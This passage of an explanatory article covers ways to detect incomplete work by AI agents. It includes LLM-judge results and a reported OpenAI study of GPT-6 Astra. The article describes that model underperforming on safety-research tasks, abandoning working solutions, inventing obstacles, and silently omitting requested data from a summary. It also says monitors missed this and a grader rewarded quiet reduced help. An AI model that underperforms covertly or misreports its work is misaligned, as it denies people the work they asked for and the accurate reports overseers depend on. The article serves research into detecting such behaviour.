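|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.642 | +0.014 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.676 | +0.020 | +0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.665 | +0.023 | +0.008 |
| Qwen3 14B with reasoning | 0.700 | +0.018 | +0.010 |
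| Qwen3 32B | 0.728 | +0.050 | +0.020 |

Only the largest judge's gain over the visible result and cost was clearly above zero. Most of that gain disappeared when the prediction also used eight simple facts from the log, such as how many files the agent had read and whether it had run its own test. For an omission as plain as a test the agent never ran, a developer may do better with simple counts from the log than with a judge. But the judges were small open models, and the gain grew with the size of the judge, so the leading models of late 2026 may add considerably more.

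Showing the 32B judge the correct bug fix made no clear difference to its scores. Telling it the result of the visible check raised its AUC by 0.103, but a developer already knows that result. The fix is a reference for the finished code, while the judge was rating the agent's work on general qualities such as how well it had reproduced the bug. The judge wasn't told to derive required steps from the fix and look for each one. The clinical-note experiments suggest that closed verdicts on each step might have helped, but Yan and colleagues didn't test them.

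### Using a matched task as the reference

All these methods require someone to decide beforehand what complete work contains. OpenAI used a different standard in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), a report on its GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had noticed that when the model helped with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. The report's main result, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, is that Astra completed about 10% of the items in a hidden rubric on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as AI capabilities work.

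The Chinese news site IT之家 explains in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that both versions used the same code, with changes only to names, comments and documentation. A score of 10% alone would suggest that the tasks were very hard, but the matched tasks show that the same model could do more. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored essentially the same on both versions, so the safety versions were probably not harder in themselves.

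The rubric recorded which pieces of work were absent, so this shortfall was measured directly. But the comparison shows the shortfall only on average and can't identify which runs fell short because of the framing. A developer also has to suspect a particular cause before building the matched pairs. The comparison doesn't establish a motive either. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

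OpenAI's monitors failed to flag the behavior in most of the sessions where staff first noticed it. In one case that IT之家 describes, the model omitted some of the requested data from an export and decided not to mention this in its summary. OpenAI also found that one grader used in training sometimes rated quietly reduced help above both full completion and an open refusal. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the problem, but a grader with that preference rewards the kind of omission that a reader is least likely to notice.

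The tendency may not be limited to safety research. OpenAI reports in its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An expert who writes a reference report in advance can't list the obstacles that arise during a particular run, but the log often records them. A developer could have one model list every error and abandoned attempt in the log without seeing the agent's report, then have a judge check whether the report mentions each important one. In the landlord's case, the list would include the two bounced emails. None of these studies tested this check, but it follows the same procedure that worked for clinical notes, with the log in place of the transcript.
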